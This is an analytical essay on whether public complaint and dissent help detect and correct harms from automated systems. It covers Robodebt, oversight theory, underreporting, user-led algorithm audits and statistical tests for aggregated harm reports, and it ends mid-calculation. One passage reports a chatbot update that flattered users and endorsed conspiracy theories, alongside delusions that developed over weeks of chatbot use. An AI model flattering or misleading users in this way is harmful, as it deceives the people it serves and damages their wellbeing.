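# Public dissent as a way of detecting and correcting harms from deployed AI

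## The question and the ideas it rests on

Governments and companies use automated systems to decide who owes money, who gets benefits and which job applicants get an interview. When such a system goes wrong, the people it affects are often the first to know. Suppose a woman on unemployment benefits gets a letter demanding that she repay a debt, because a computer spread her annual earnings evenly across every fortnight of the year. She worked for five months and claimed benefits for the other seven, so she rings the agency to say that she owes nothing. Many Australians made calls like this under Robodebt, a debt-recovery scheme of the late 2010s.

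She calls to get help, and her call is also a small piece of evidence about the system. Do governments and companies that punish, hide or discourage such complaints lose the ability to notice when their systems hurt people? Where people can complain freely, does anyone act on their complaints?

A *deployed AI system* is an algorithm or model in use on people, such as a formula used to detect benefit fraud or a chatbot with millions of users. The term is broader here than in ordinary usage because it includes simple automated rules that decide cases at scale. The averaging rule in the example uses no machine learning, but that makes no difference to the woman with the letter. *Harm* is a person's loss of money, liberty, health, reputation, or a service they had a right to, caused by what the system does.

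*Public dissent* is complaint, criticism, protest or press exposure that other members of the public can see. A *private complaint*, like the phone call, goes to an official or a company out of public view. *Error correction* means noticing that a system causes harm and then changing or stopping the system, while *redress* means repairing the harm to those who suffered it. An agency can do one without the other, for example by refunding one persistent caller while leaving the formula running, or by quietly fixing the formula without returning the money.

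### From a harm to its correction

A complaint has to go through seven steps before it changes anything. Suppression, meaning anything a government or company does to stop grievances from arising or being passed on, can happen at every step after the first.

| Step | In the example | How suppression can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm occurs | The agency demands money that the woman does not owe | (Suppression starts later) |
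| 2. Someone notices it | She checks the sum against her payslips | The agency does not show how it reached the sum |
| 3. Someone attributes it to the system | She works out that a formula made the mistake and she did not | The agency conceals that a computer made the decision |
| 4. Someone voices it | She rings the agency, posts online or talks to a reporter | Fear of the police, or of losing the benefit, keeps her quiet |
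| 5. Someone passes it on | The call handler reports the fault to a superior | A manager who needs good figures drops the report, or a censor deletes the post |
| 6. Someone combines it with others | An analyst or journalist sees hundreds of similar cases | Complainants cannot find one another, and nobody outside may see the files |
| 7. Someone acts on it | The agency stops using the formula | The government silences the court, newspaper or opposition party that could force it to act |

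Complaints are also lost at every one of these steps when nobody is suppressing anything, because people are busy, letters are confusing and call handlers forget. Suppose half of all cases survive each of steps 2 to 5. Only one harm in sixteen would then reach anybody who could compare it with others. Because the losses multiply in this way, mild discouragement at several steps can do as much damage as a ban at one. Suppression can also hide a harm from AI when its purpose has nothing to do with AI. A censor who deletes angry posts about an agency to prevent a protest also deletes the description of the faulty formula in those posts.

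### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), asked how a firm, an organisation or a state finds out that it is getting worse. Its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or say that something is wrong, which he called voice. Exit is easy where there is a rival to go to, and it shows up quickly in sales figures, but a manager cannot learn from a cancelled subscription what the fault was. Voice takes time and sometimes courage, but it gives more detail. Easy exit can also reduce voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would have complained, may be the first to leave. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people in place long enough to complain.

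Exit is often impossible with a state's algorithm. A benefits claimant has no second agency to turn to. The woman in the example could stop claiming, but she would still owe the debt, and the agency would see her departure as a fall in the number of claimants, which a ministry may well count as a success. She could emigrate, but that is an extreme way to escape one calculation, and some governments prevent people from leaving. Companies' systems vary more. A dissatisfied chatbot user can switch to a competitor in minutes, whereas a job applicant rejected by a screening program was never its customer and has nothing to cancel. Where people cannot exit, voice is nearly the only signal they can send, so suppressing it does the most harm there.

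### Alarms and patrols

Public dissent needs someone to listen to it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a study of the US Congress, gave political science its standard terms for two ways a legislature can watch over government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress on its own initiative inspects a sample of what agencies do. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of departing from what Congress wanted, and seek a remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives annual budget hearings as an example of police-patrol oversight. Its example of fire-alarm oversight is from 2014, when news outlets and an inspector general reported long waits for care at veterans' hospitals and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists.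 Congress then investigated and passed legislation.

Applied to AI, a patrol is a routine audit of an algorithm and an alarm is a complaint from someone it has harmed. Alarms take the overseer little effort because other people do the watching, and an agency may be more careful if it expects one. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) brings together their known defects from several lines of research. People raise the alarm when an error hurts them but keep quiet when it helps them, as when students complain only about grades that are too low. An agency that relied only on complaints would therefore hear from people it wrongly billed but rarely from people it wrongly paid. Overseers also learn to ignore people who raise the alarm too often, a problem that game theorists found in a model of dissenting judges. Finally, an audience can easily dismiss an alarm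 as fake if it is hard to check, so the system also relies on trusted journalists and other fact-checkers.

Secrecy can disable alarms altogether. Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, found that Congress's oversight of the intelligence agencies relied on alarms, though hardly anyone outside could raise one. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told them that intelligence is a "black box" because it lacks the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of government. An algorithm whose operator keeps its rules secret is similar in some ways, but a person who gets a false bill at least knows about the bill, while a target of surveillance may never learn of the surveillance.

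### Why silence is hard to read

A fire alarm works only if people dare to pull it. The economist Timur Kuran gave the name *preference falsification* to stating in public a view that one does not hold in private. In the model of Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, a person with private opinion x chooses a public position y so as to maximise

V = R(y) + N(y | x).

R stands for the rewards and punishments that follow from the public position, and N for the satisfaction of being true to oneself, which shrinks as y moves away from x. The formula leaves out the benefit of living under a better government, because one person's stand is too small to bring that government about. So people who dislike a regime support it in public as long as the opposition seems weak, and everybody misjudges how strong the regime is. In September 1977, a CIA study described the Shah of Iran's position as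 very secure, sixteen months before the Iranian revolution drove him out.

The victims of a faulty system can misjudge things in the same way. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) describes how, before communism fell in Eastern Europe, people who hid their dislike of the regime misled themselves and everyone else about the chances of an uprising. Someone who sees no other complaints about a debt letter may likewise conclude that the mistake must be her own. But unlike Kuran's citizen, she stands to get her own money back, so a quiet phone call can be worth making even where a public protest is not. Private complaints may therefore continue under a level of repression that stops open dissent.

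This is also a problem for the ruler. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, observes that a dictator cannot use his power to find out whether the population really worships him or only does so on command. His example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks understood music. The *dictator's dilemma* is that the more people fear a ruler, the more they hide what they think, and the less the ruler knows about the dangers ahead.

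Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned this into a formal model. Let p be the probability, before anyone has spoken, that the ruler is popular, and let q be the probability that an unpopular ruler hears expressions of support all the same. The model assumes that a popular ruler always hears support, and that q rises with repression. When support is what the ruler hears, the probability that it is genuine is

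p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Take p = 0.4. In a mild regime with q = 0.1, the cheering raises the probability that the ruler is popular to 0.87. In a harsh one with q = 0.9, it comes to 0.43, so the cheers have told the ruler almost nothing. The same sum works for silence about a billing formula, if p is the chance that the formula is sound and q the chance that a faulty one draws no complaints. (Sound formulas draw some complaints too, which this leaves out.)

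Wintrobe inferred that more powerful dictators have more reason to be afraid. Gehlbach and colleagues show that this does not always follow, because a repressive ruler can easily send out the security forces without knowing whether there is a threat. Force makes up for not knowing who is angry, but an official who doesn't know which formula is wrong has no blanket remedy short of switching every system off. On the other hand, a billing error seldom threatens anyone's hold on power, so people may feel safer talking about it than about the ruler, and the ruler may have less reason to stop them or to listen.

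### Information and pressure

Dissent can give those responsible information they lacked, and it can pressure them to fix a fault they already know about. A private complaint may provide a lot of information but almost no pressure, while a march against a formula whose defects the minister already understands applies a lot of pressure but provides almost no new information.

The US intelligence committees oversee agencies but have limited freedom to make their concerns public. Peter Hoekstra, a former chair of the House committee, told Grossman and Simon that members overseeing education policy had freely used public hearings and press conferences to shame officials, but had to be far more careful with intelligence. Grossman and Simon argue that Congress's own secrecy rules kept it from rousing public anger over the National Security Agency's warrantless monitoring of international calls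 and emails. That anger came only after insiders talked to the *New York Times*, which published the story in December 2005.

The best guide to whether an outcry revealed a harm or pressured the people in charge to correct it is what they knew beforehand, and when they learned it. If they already had the evidence, the outcry worked through pressure.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The main hypothesis is that suppressing grievances removes signals of AI harm, so faults in deployed systems go unnoticed for longer and do more damage. The political scientist Henry Farrell comes closest to stating this in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), which restates an argument he made with Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace. They argued that machine learning can produce biases that reinforce themselves, and that these are likely to be worse under authoritarian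 rule, which has far fewer channels of open criticism to correct them. A policing model, for example, can reinforce its own bias by sending more patrols to one district and then learning from the extra arrests there. Farrell describes the claims in the original article as plausibility claims, and they should be given no more weight than that.

The hypothesis would be supported if similar faults lasted longer where people could not complain, or if officials learned of failures long after the victims did. It would be weakened if officials in repressive settings learned of faults just as early by other means. A short list of known failures in a censored country is not evidence for or against it, because a harm that nobody could report may leave no record.

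One rival claim is that authoritarian states have workable substitutes for open complaint. Farrell says rulers run secret opinion polls and set up petition systems because they want to know what the public thinks without letting the public know it. Communist Czechoslovakia had such polls, and Kuran records in a note that every issue of the bulletin reporting them carried a warning to researchers not to show it even to friends. Censorship can also be selective. According to Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, the Chinese state removes posts that might lead to collective action but leaves much other criticism up, which keeps the internet useful for monitoring. They add that a central government with no independent sources comes to depend on regional officials and security services, who have their own agendas. There are also formal models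 of this trade-off between suppressing criticism and learning from it.

The strongest evidence for this rival view would be a case in which petitions, internal polls or monitoring exposed a faulty system and officials repaired it before any public outcry. If officials made repairs only after a scandal had slipped past the censors, then open dissent prompted the repairs. Even if the substitutes for open dissent provide good information, a secret poll is designed to put no pressure on rulers, so it can lead them to correct only the faults they already want to correct.

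The other rival claim is that democracies often hear complaints and ignore them, so the failure occurs at the seventh step. The proof would be memos in an agency's own files showing that officials had received the complaints, understood them and carried on. The claim would be much weaker if the files showed instead that the complaints had never got past the call centre, or that officials acted soon after they saw the pattern. It is compatible with the main hypothesis, because freedom to complain could be necessary for finding faults and still do little for the people who complain if nobody with the power to stop the system has a reason to do so.

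## How people harmed by an AI system notice, attribute and report it

Many harms from deployed AI systems go unreported even without censorship, because the people affected don't notice them, don't know that a computer caused them, or decide that complaining isn't worth the trouble. Any estimate of the damage done by suppressing complaints has to first account for the harms that would have gone unreported anyway.

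### Noticing

The woman with the debt letter noticed the harm as soon as she opened the envelope. Suppose she is also looking for work, and a job website shows her slightly worse vacancies than it shows a man with the same record. She sees a page of ordinary vacancies and has no way of knowing that better ones are missing.

In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) compared the jobs that China's four largest job boards recommended to male and female profiles that were otherwise identical. The jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less (20 yuan on a monthly salary of 10,000 yuan), asked for 0.9% less experience and came from smaller firms. No applicant could find the pay gap in her own recommendations, even if she suspected it, because it appears only as an average over many pairs of profiles. Candidates also cannot see where they rank in a recruiter's search results.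 For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2026) had to collect results from a wide range of occupations before they could test the ranking for bias by gender and race.

Some harms escape notice because they build up slowly. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) contrast two problems with the chatbot ChatGPT in spring 2025. An update in April made it flatter its users and endorse conspiracy theories. Users complained online, and its maker, OpenAI, withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues conjecture that the response was quick partly because the flattery seemed to affect everybody and produced funny screenshots, which spread easily. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises involving "spiritual delusions" that had developed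 over weeks of conversation with the chatbot. Someone who believes that a chatbot chose them for a special purpose is unlikely to report this as a fault, and a partner or friend may be the first to notice it.

### Attributing the harm to a system

People who do notice a harm may not suspect an algorithm. In a survey of 3,513 UK residents, 90% had heard of facial recognition in policing but only 18% knew that AI was used to assess welfare benefits (Say, 2025, for the news site UKAuthority). A claimant who gets a wrong decision is therefore more likely to blame a clerk, or herself. Two-thirds of the respondents said that they had experienced harm from AI. ITI's *What does the public really think about AI?* (2025), a summary by a British translators' association, gives false information, financial fraud and deepfakes as examples, all of which victims can recognise, at least afterwards. These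 answers leave out people who were harmed without knowing it.

People often suspect that a system has treated them unfairly only after they see someone else's result. The entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson found that his credit limit on the Apple Card was twenty times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns. Without his limit for comparison, she might have attributed a low limit to something in her record. Strangers whom the same formula treats differently will probably never find out, because they don't see each other's finances as married couples do.

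Comparisons can also mislead. *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Hinchliffe, 2025) describes how women changed their names or gender settings on LinkedIn in November 2025 to see whether more people would see their posts. One woman's views rose by 818% in a day compared with the previous week, and another's reach rose by 220%. A third woman's visibility fell, which she attributed to her profile now registering her as a Black man. LinkedIn replied that its algorithm does not use gender or race to decide who sees a post, and that side-by-side snapshots are unreliable. It had a point about the snapshots, since a post's topic and timing also affect its reach. Even a real difference would not prove that the algorithm used gender. The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* quotes the view that members' own bias might be shaping the algorithm,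 which could favour men without any information about gender. The women had good reason to be suspicious, but a company can easily dismiss this kind of evidence.

### Who complains

The *reporting rate* is the share of harmed people who complain through a channel that someone reads. Calculating it requires knowing how many people were harmed, and for AI systems that number is usually missing. The best measurements of reporting rates come from consumer fraud and city services.

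Only about 5% of consumer fraud victims complain, according to surveys cited by Grosz and Raval. *What Determines Consumer Complaints?* (2016), by Devesh Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), compares the number of victims in legal cases with the number of complaints in a database used by law enforcement. One case had 12,311,307 victims and 4,271 complaints, or about one complaint for every 2,900 victims. Another had 2,010,169 victims and 1,403 complaints, or about one for every 1,400. Some victims may have complained elsewhere, and others may never have realised they had been cheated.

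Complaint rates also differ between communities. Raval's later study, *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, compares the people who complained with the known victims. Its main result, as quoted in Consumer Action's *New report* (2018), is that heavily Black areas were 44% less likely to complain, and heavily Hispanic areas 36% less likely, relative to how often residents fell victim. Yet in a separate working paper, Raval found that heavily Black areas send in more complaints per resident than other areas. These results can both hold if people in those areas suffer more fraud. An official who looked only at the number of complaints would wrongly conclude that people there were especially likely to report fraud, when they were reporting a smaller share of it.

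Raval found evidence that people in these areas stay silent because of lower trust or weaker social ties, not because they lack information. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) blame poor information about AI harms for the public's frequent failure to report them. They did not measure this, and if Raval's explanation also applies to AI, better information will help less than they hope.

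For city services there is no list of victims. If a neighbourhood reports few fallen trees, it may have few fallen trees or few people who bother to report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to tell the difference by using duplicate reports. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is down. Any later reports of the same tree show how readily people there report a problem that certainly exists. Liu and colleagues therefore start a clock just after the first report and stop it when an inspector or work crew comes, or after a fixed period. In the simplest version of their method, the number of reports per day is

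λ = (later reports of all incidents) / (total days on the clock).

If reports of an incident come in independently and at a steady rate of λ per day, the average wait between the incident and its first report is 1/λ days. Suppose 100 fallen trees are tracked for a combined 500 days after their first reports and receive 50 further reports in that time. Then λ is 0.1, and it takes an average of ten days for someone to first report a fallen tree.

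Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version, which adjusts for the type and seriousness of each problem, to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees. They estimated that a typical hazardous tree is first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. A typical problem with roots, sewers or pavements, which is often underground, takes 111 and 221 days, about fifty times as long in each borough, although it is also less urgent. Reporting speed differed by up to a factor of three between smaller neighbourhoods. Reporting was faster in places with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents, and results from Chicago were broadly similar. The estimates assume a steady reporting rate, so the ratios between places are more reliable than the exact numbers of days.

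The method needs several independent witnesses to the same problem. Any passer-by can report a fallen tree, but only the woman who received the debt letter can report it, so nobody can use duplicate reports to work out how many such letters went unreported. Reporting is also harder for her. She has to find the error, explain it in writing or wait on the telephone, and perhaps take time off work. She also depends on the agency she is accusing, whereas a person who reports a tree risks nothing. Even if no official threatens her, she may fear for her benefit or expect the agency to ignore her. If distrust keeps people from reporting fraud by private companies, it probably matters at least as much when the agency is at fault, but none of these studies measured that.

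### Finding faults by comparing experiences

People who cannot prove anything alone can sometimes do so together. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase to describe how ordinary users detect and investigate harmful behaviour by algorithms as they use them. They collected 15 cases, studied four closely, and derived a sequence of phases from those four: someone comes across a problem, tells others, tests explanations with them, and ideally gets a remedy.

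A well-known case began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a picture of a video call with a darker-skinned colleague. Twitter's software, which cropped large pictures automatically, showed only the lighter-skinned user in the preview. He swapped the two halves of the picture and got the same result. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that the software might be selecting McConnell's red tie over Obama's blue one, so a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it but had missed the problem. After the users' tests, it promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to give users more control. The tests were not a random sample, but anyone could repeat them in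 a minute, so users quickly ruled out weak explanations.

Correct complaints did not always get the most attention. On Yelp, a review site, business owners suspected that the company hid good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They discussed this for years in Yelp's own forums, and their suspicions led to many lawsuits and a lot of publicity, but nobody proved the bias and the lawsuits failed. On Booking.com, hotel guests who chose the lowest mark in every category found that the site still gave the hotel 2.5 out of 10, which a researcher later confirmed. But guests could tell one another about the problem on the site only by mentioning it in their hotel reviews, and few people outside heard about it. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Yelp complaint got more attention partly because the owners could communicate with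 one another, but note that the owners also had their livelihoods at stake. Shen and colleagues found their cases partly through news and social media, so their collection probably leaves out most of the attempts that came to nothing.

A case from 2025 took much more organisation to detect. Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, offered retailers software that tested different prices on different customers to learn what people would pay. Each shopper saw only one price for an item and had nothing to compare it with. Instacart wrote on its website, "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." For *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and two partners asked volunteers to fill identical baskets from the same shop at the same moment, mostly over video calls, and to take screenshots. About 74% of the items had more than one price. A dozen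 eggs at one Washington shop cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, and the totals for identical baskets differed by about 7% on average.

The test also illustrates how hard it is to document a hidden harm. Of the 437 people who sent in prices, only 193 provided usable data, even though they were comfortable with technology and staff had guided them through the process. Others had trouble with the screenshots, chose the wrong size of a product or did not want to open an account. The researchers had good evidence that prices differed, but none that Instacart was singling out particular groups. They found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, income, gender or race, though with so few participants they could have missed a small one.

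*Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, by Consumer Reports, one of the partners, describes the response to the findings, which came out on 9 December 2025. At least twelve members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the FTC, and Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an investigation. On 22 December Instacart ended the price tests, though it kept testing discounts and promotions. Instacart had known about its experiments from the start, but the comparison informed shoppers, whose anger, along with that of politicians, put pressure on the company.

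### Which harms complaint can reveal

The table sorts harms by whether victims can see them, how soon they appear, and whether they affect a few people severely or many people slightly.

| Harm | Visible or hidden | Immediate or delayed | Concentrated or diffuse | Can complaint reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False debt notice | Visible | Immediate | Concentrated | Yes, though victims may not know that a formula made the mistake |
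| Biased cropping of photographs | Visible | Immediate | Diffuse | Yes, and quickly, because anyone can repeat the test |
| Different prices for the same goods | Hidden | Immediate | Diffuse | Only if shoppers compare prices at the same moment |
| Worse job recommendations or a lower ranking | Hidden | Delayed, as lost chances add up | Diffuse | Hardly ever; someone has to run an audit |
| Delusions that grow over weeks with a chatbot | Hidden from the user | Delayed | Concentrated | Partly, often late and through relatives |
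| Benefits paid to people with no right to them | Visible to the recipient | Immediate | Diffuse | Rarely, because the recipients gain |
| Wrongful arrest after a false face match | Visible | Immediate | Concentrated | Yes, but only after the arrest |
| Death from a wrong medical dose | Visible | Immediate | Concentrated | Only after the death, and only if someone suspects the software |

Complaint works best for harms that are visible, concentrated and repeated, because the early victims can then protect the later ones. Suppose that a system harms h people a day, that it takes d days for complaints to alert the operator, and that the operator needs another c days to stop it. The number of people harmed is then

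h × (d + c).

If a system harms 50 people a day, and it takes 20 days to raise the alarm and another 10 to stop the system, 1,500 people are harmed. If the harm is a false debt, the agency can repay them all, although it cannot undo the worry. If the harm is a fatal dose, faster complaints save later patients but not earlier ones. If a system does all its damage in one sudden failure, complaints come too late to protect anyone. Reports of near misses can help if the system fails harmlessly a few times first, but nobody can count on that. Testing and inspection for sudden and irreversible harms therefore have to come before the system goes into use.

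Hidden harms need inspection because their victims have nothing to report. Even visible problems can be hard to map from complaints alone. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 9.6 million complaints to New York City with about a million official inspections, leaving out those that a complaint had prompted, to predict the condition of streets, parks, restaurants and other things in each neighbourhood. Predictions from complaints alone had a correlation of only 0.10 with what inspectors found, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Adding past inspections raised the correlation to 0.53. Complaints were useful for locating rats, especially where inspections were scarce, but were of little use for predicting the other four kinds of problem that inspectors had rated.

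Inspection also has weaknesses. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes and found that public inspectors, who are short of staff, tend to inspect in response to a complaint or a risk rule. Inspectors who work this way will miss a hidden harm that draws no complaints and that the rule doesn't cover. Inspectors can also measure the wrong thing. The US government's standards institute regularly tested facial recognition programs but for years did not check whether they worked equally well for different groups. It began to do so after an outside audit called Gender Shades, and found that some programs were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Gender Shades began with the researcher Joy Buolamwini's own experience of face-analysis software, which could not detect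 her face unless she put on a white mask.

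## How scattered complaints become evidence of a faulty system

A man who is refused a mortgage cannot tell from the rejection letter whether the lender's algorithm is unfair to people like him or he was just a poor risk. Someone who collected a few hundred such letters and knew who else had applied might be able to tell.

The term *incident database* can mean either a catalogue of known accidents, mostly taken from news stories about many AI systems, or a collection of reports from individuals about their own experience with a single system. The catalogue can be used to count accidents, but not to work out how often any one system fails. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, deal only with individual reports, and ask how the person running the database can tell whether the system harms some groups more than others.

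### Testing whether a group is over-represented

The administrator knows who uses the system, for instance everyone who applied for a loan, but not who has been harmed. Reports arrive one at a time. Take one group, such as women under 25, and define three numbers:

- μ₀ is the group's share of everyone the system deals with.
- μ is the group's share of the people who report.
- β is a factor greater than 1, which the administrator chooses.

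The test checks whether the group's share of reports, μ, is greater than β times its share of applicants, μ₀. If the group makes up 10% of applicants and β is 1.75, the threshold is 17.5% of reports.

A group might send too many reports only because its members complain readily. To get from reports to harm, let RR be the group's relative risk, meaning its rate of harm divided by the average rate. Let k be the number of reports per harm in the group, divided by the same ratio for the whole population. (Reports per harm include mistaken reports, so this is not quite the reporting rate.) By Bayes' rule,

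μ / μ₀ = P(report | group) / P(report).

The probability of a report equals the probability of harm times the number of reports per harm, for the group and for the population alike. Dividing one by the other gives

μ / μ₀ = RR × k.

Now suppose the test finds that μ is at least βμ₀, and the administrator is willing to assume that k is at most b. Then

RR = (μ / μ₀) / k ≥ β / b.

In Dai and colleagues' example, no group over-reports by more than 25% (b = 1.25), and the test flags a group at β = 1.75. A flagged group's relative risk is then at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, which means the system harms its members at least 40% more often than average.

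The reports provide evidence about β, but b is an assumption. A lender could dismiss the finding by arguing that b is 2, meaning that the group complains twice as readily as everyone else. The bound would then be 1.75/2 = 0.875, which is no evidence of extra harm. The lender might be right, since New York neighbourhoods differed by up to a factor of three in how fast they reported street problems.

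With different assumptions, the same test can say something about how many members of a group are harmed. Let w be the share of the group that the system harms. Let u be the rate at which its harmed members report and v the rate at which its unharmed members report, both as multiples of the population's overall reporting rate. Then μ/μ₀ = uw + v(1 − w), and if u is larger than v,

w ≥ (β − v) / (u − v).

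With β = 1.5, u = 2 and v = 1, at least half the group has suffered harm, which would be alarming for almost any system.

### Checking after every report

An administrator will want to check the figures whenever a new report comes in. Ordinary significance tests are meant to be run once, after all the data have been collected, and anyone who repeats one after every report will eventually get a positive result by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore adapt sequential tests, which stay valid no matter how often the administrator checks. The administrator chooses α, the highest acceptable probability of ever wrongly flagging any group, and divides it equally among the m groups.

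One version of the test counts the group's reports. After n reports in total, it flags the group if the count exceeds

nβμ₀ + C√(2.07 n ln(m(2 + log₂ n)² / α)).

The first term is the largest number of reports that would be unremarkable, and the second allows for chance and repeated checks. With C = 1/2, the limit on false alarms holds for any number of reports. A smaller C, based on a large-sample approximation, gives faster alarms but a weaker guarantee.

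The other version works like a series of bets. The administrator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the group's share of reports is above βμ₀. Each report multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(x − βμ₀),

where x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet, which the algorithm adjusts as it goes along. Suppose that βμ₀ is 0.2 and λ stays at 0.5. A report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair and large winnings are unlikely. The chance that the stake ever passes 290 is at most 1 in 290. If the group in fact sends 40% of reports, the stake typically grows by 7.4% per report and passes 290 after about 80 reports. The threshold is m/α, so 290 is the right figure for 29 groups and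 an α of 0.1.

If two groups are over-represented among complaints by the same factor, both versions of the test tend to flag the smaller group later.

### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on a harm that was already known. Covid-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of side effects from patients, health workers and manufacturers. Dai and colleagues took the 2021 reports that mentioned myocarditis, in the order they arrived, and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They set β at 2, assuming that the unharmed members of any group report at no more than twice the population's overall rate.

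The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. With a stricter β of 3, it flagged the young men on 5 April, after 80 reports. Researchers later confirmed that young men were the worst affected, using far more data. The comparison benefits from some hindsight, because somebody had to know to search for myocarditis, and in early 2021 that suspicion came from doctors' case studies. Health workers and manufacturers also have a duty to report to VAERS, whereas nobody has to report a wrong debt letter.

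The mortgage test was harder. Journalists had found racial disparities in US lending decisions from 2019 that remained after they accounted for applicants' finances. No one had collected complaints, so Dai and colleagues simulated them, using data on 183,000 applicants to three large lenders. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and looked for disparities among 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. In one simulation, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances filed reports, compared with 10% of those in the worst financial state. In another, the percentages were reversed, so many reports came from people with weak grounds for complaint. The table shows averages for the betting test over 100 random orderings of the reports.

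| β | Who reports most | Reports before the first alarm | True relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 |
| 1.2 | Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 |
| 1.8 | Applicants with healthy finances | 16,425 (in 99 of the 100 runs) | 1.98 |
| 1.8 | Applicants with poor finances | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The betting test found groups that really were worse off even when most reports came from people with weak grounds for complaint, but a high β made it very slow. Faster methods were less reliable. At β = 1.6, with reports mostly from applicants in poor financial health, the counting test with the smaller C raised its first alarm after only 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, so they were barely worse off. The betting test took 1,688 reports and found groups with a relative risk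 of 1.71.

These figures are all numbers of reports, not days. In the simulations, between 10% and 90% of refused applicants reported, depending on their finances. One of the fraud cases Raval studied drew one complaint for every 2,900 victims. At that rate, 638 reports would require nearly two million victims.

### Who collects the reports

A test is useful only if someone gathers the reports and is prepared to act on the result. In their later paper, Dai and colleagues call such an arrangement *aggregated individual reporting*. People affected by one system report their own experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and acts when certain patterns appear. Dai and colleagues knew of no such public scheme in mainstream use for an AI system.

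Dai and colleagues contrast the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Customers can get redress this way, but the process is designed to resolve complaints one by one. Academics have found worrying patterns in the same complaints, though Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from analysing them together. VAERS staff look for side effects that are reported unusually often, and have discovered several this way without needing any single report to prove that a vaccine was the cause.

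What happens to the reports depends partly on who administers them. A company that collects reports about its own chatbot knows when it released each update and can withdraw a bad one, but it can also define the problem narrowly or keep the results to itself. A hospital that buys an AI scribe, which writes up notes from medical appointments, can ask its doctors to report errors. If the reports show that the scribe often misrecords drugs taken on a schedule, the hospital can warn its staff and press the supplier for a fix. A charity has only the reports and no access to the system, but it can go to the newspapers or to court.

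Outsiders have had mixed success. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's own recommendations were disproportionately to blame and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm. FairFare, a project that collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, helped them organise and led to legislation. Such work is hard to fund over many years, and some projects have disappeared.

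### How much delay does fear cause?

The following illustration uses invented numbers. An agency makes N = 100,000 decisions a month. A new fault makes a share e = 2% of them wrong, and a share r = 5% of the people wronged complain. The number of genuine complaints each month is

s = N × e × r = 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 100.

The agency also gets B = 400 complaints a month about other things. The analyst only counts complaints, so they cannot tell these apart from the genuine ones.

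The background varies by chance. If complaints arrive independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For a mean of 400 complaints, the standard deviation is 20. If the analyst raises the alarm when the total is five standard deviations above the background, chance alone would trigger it in about one month in a million. Reaching that threshold in one month takes 100 extra complaints, which is exactly the number the fault produces.

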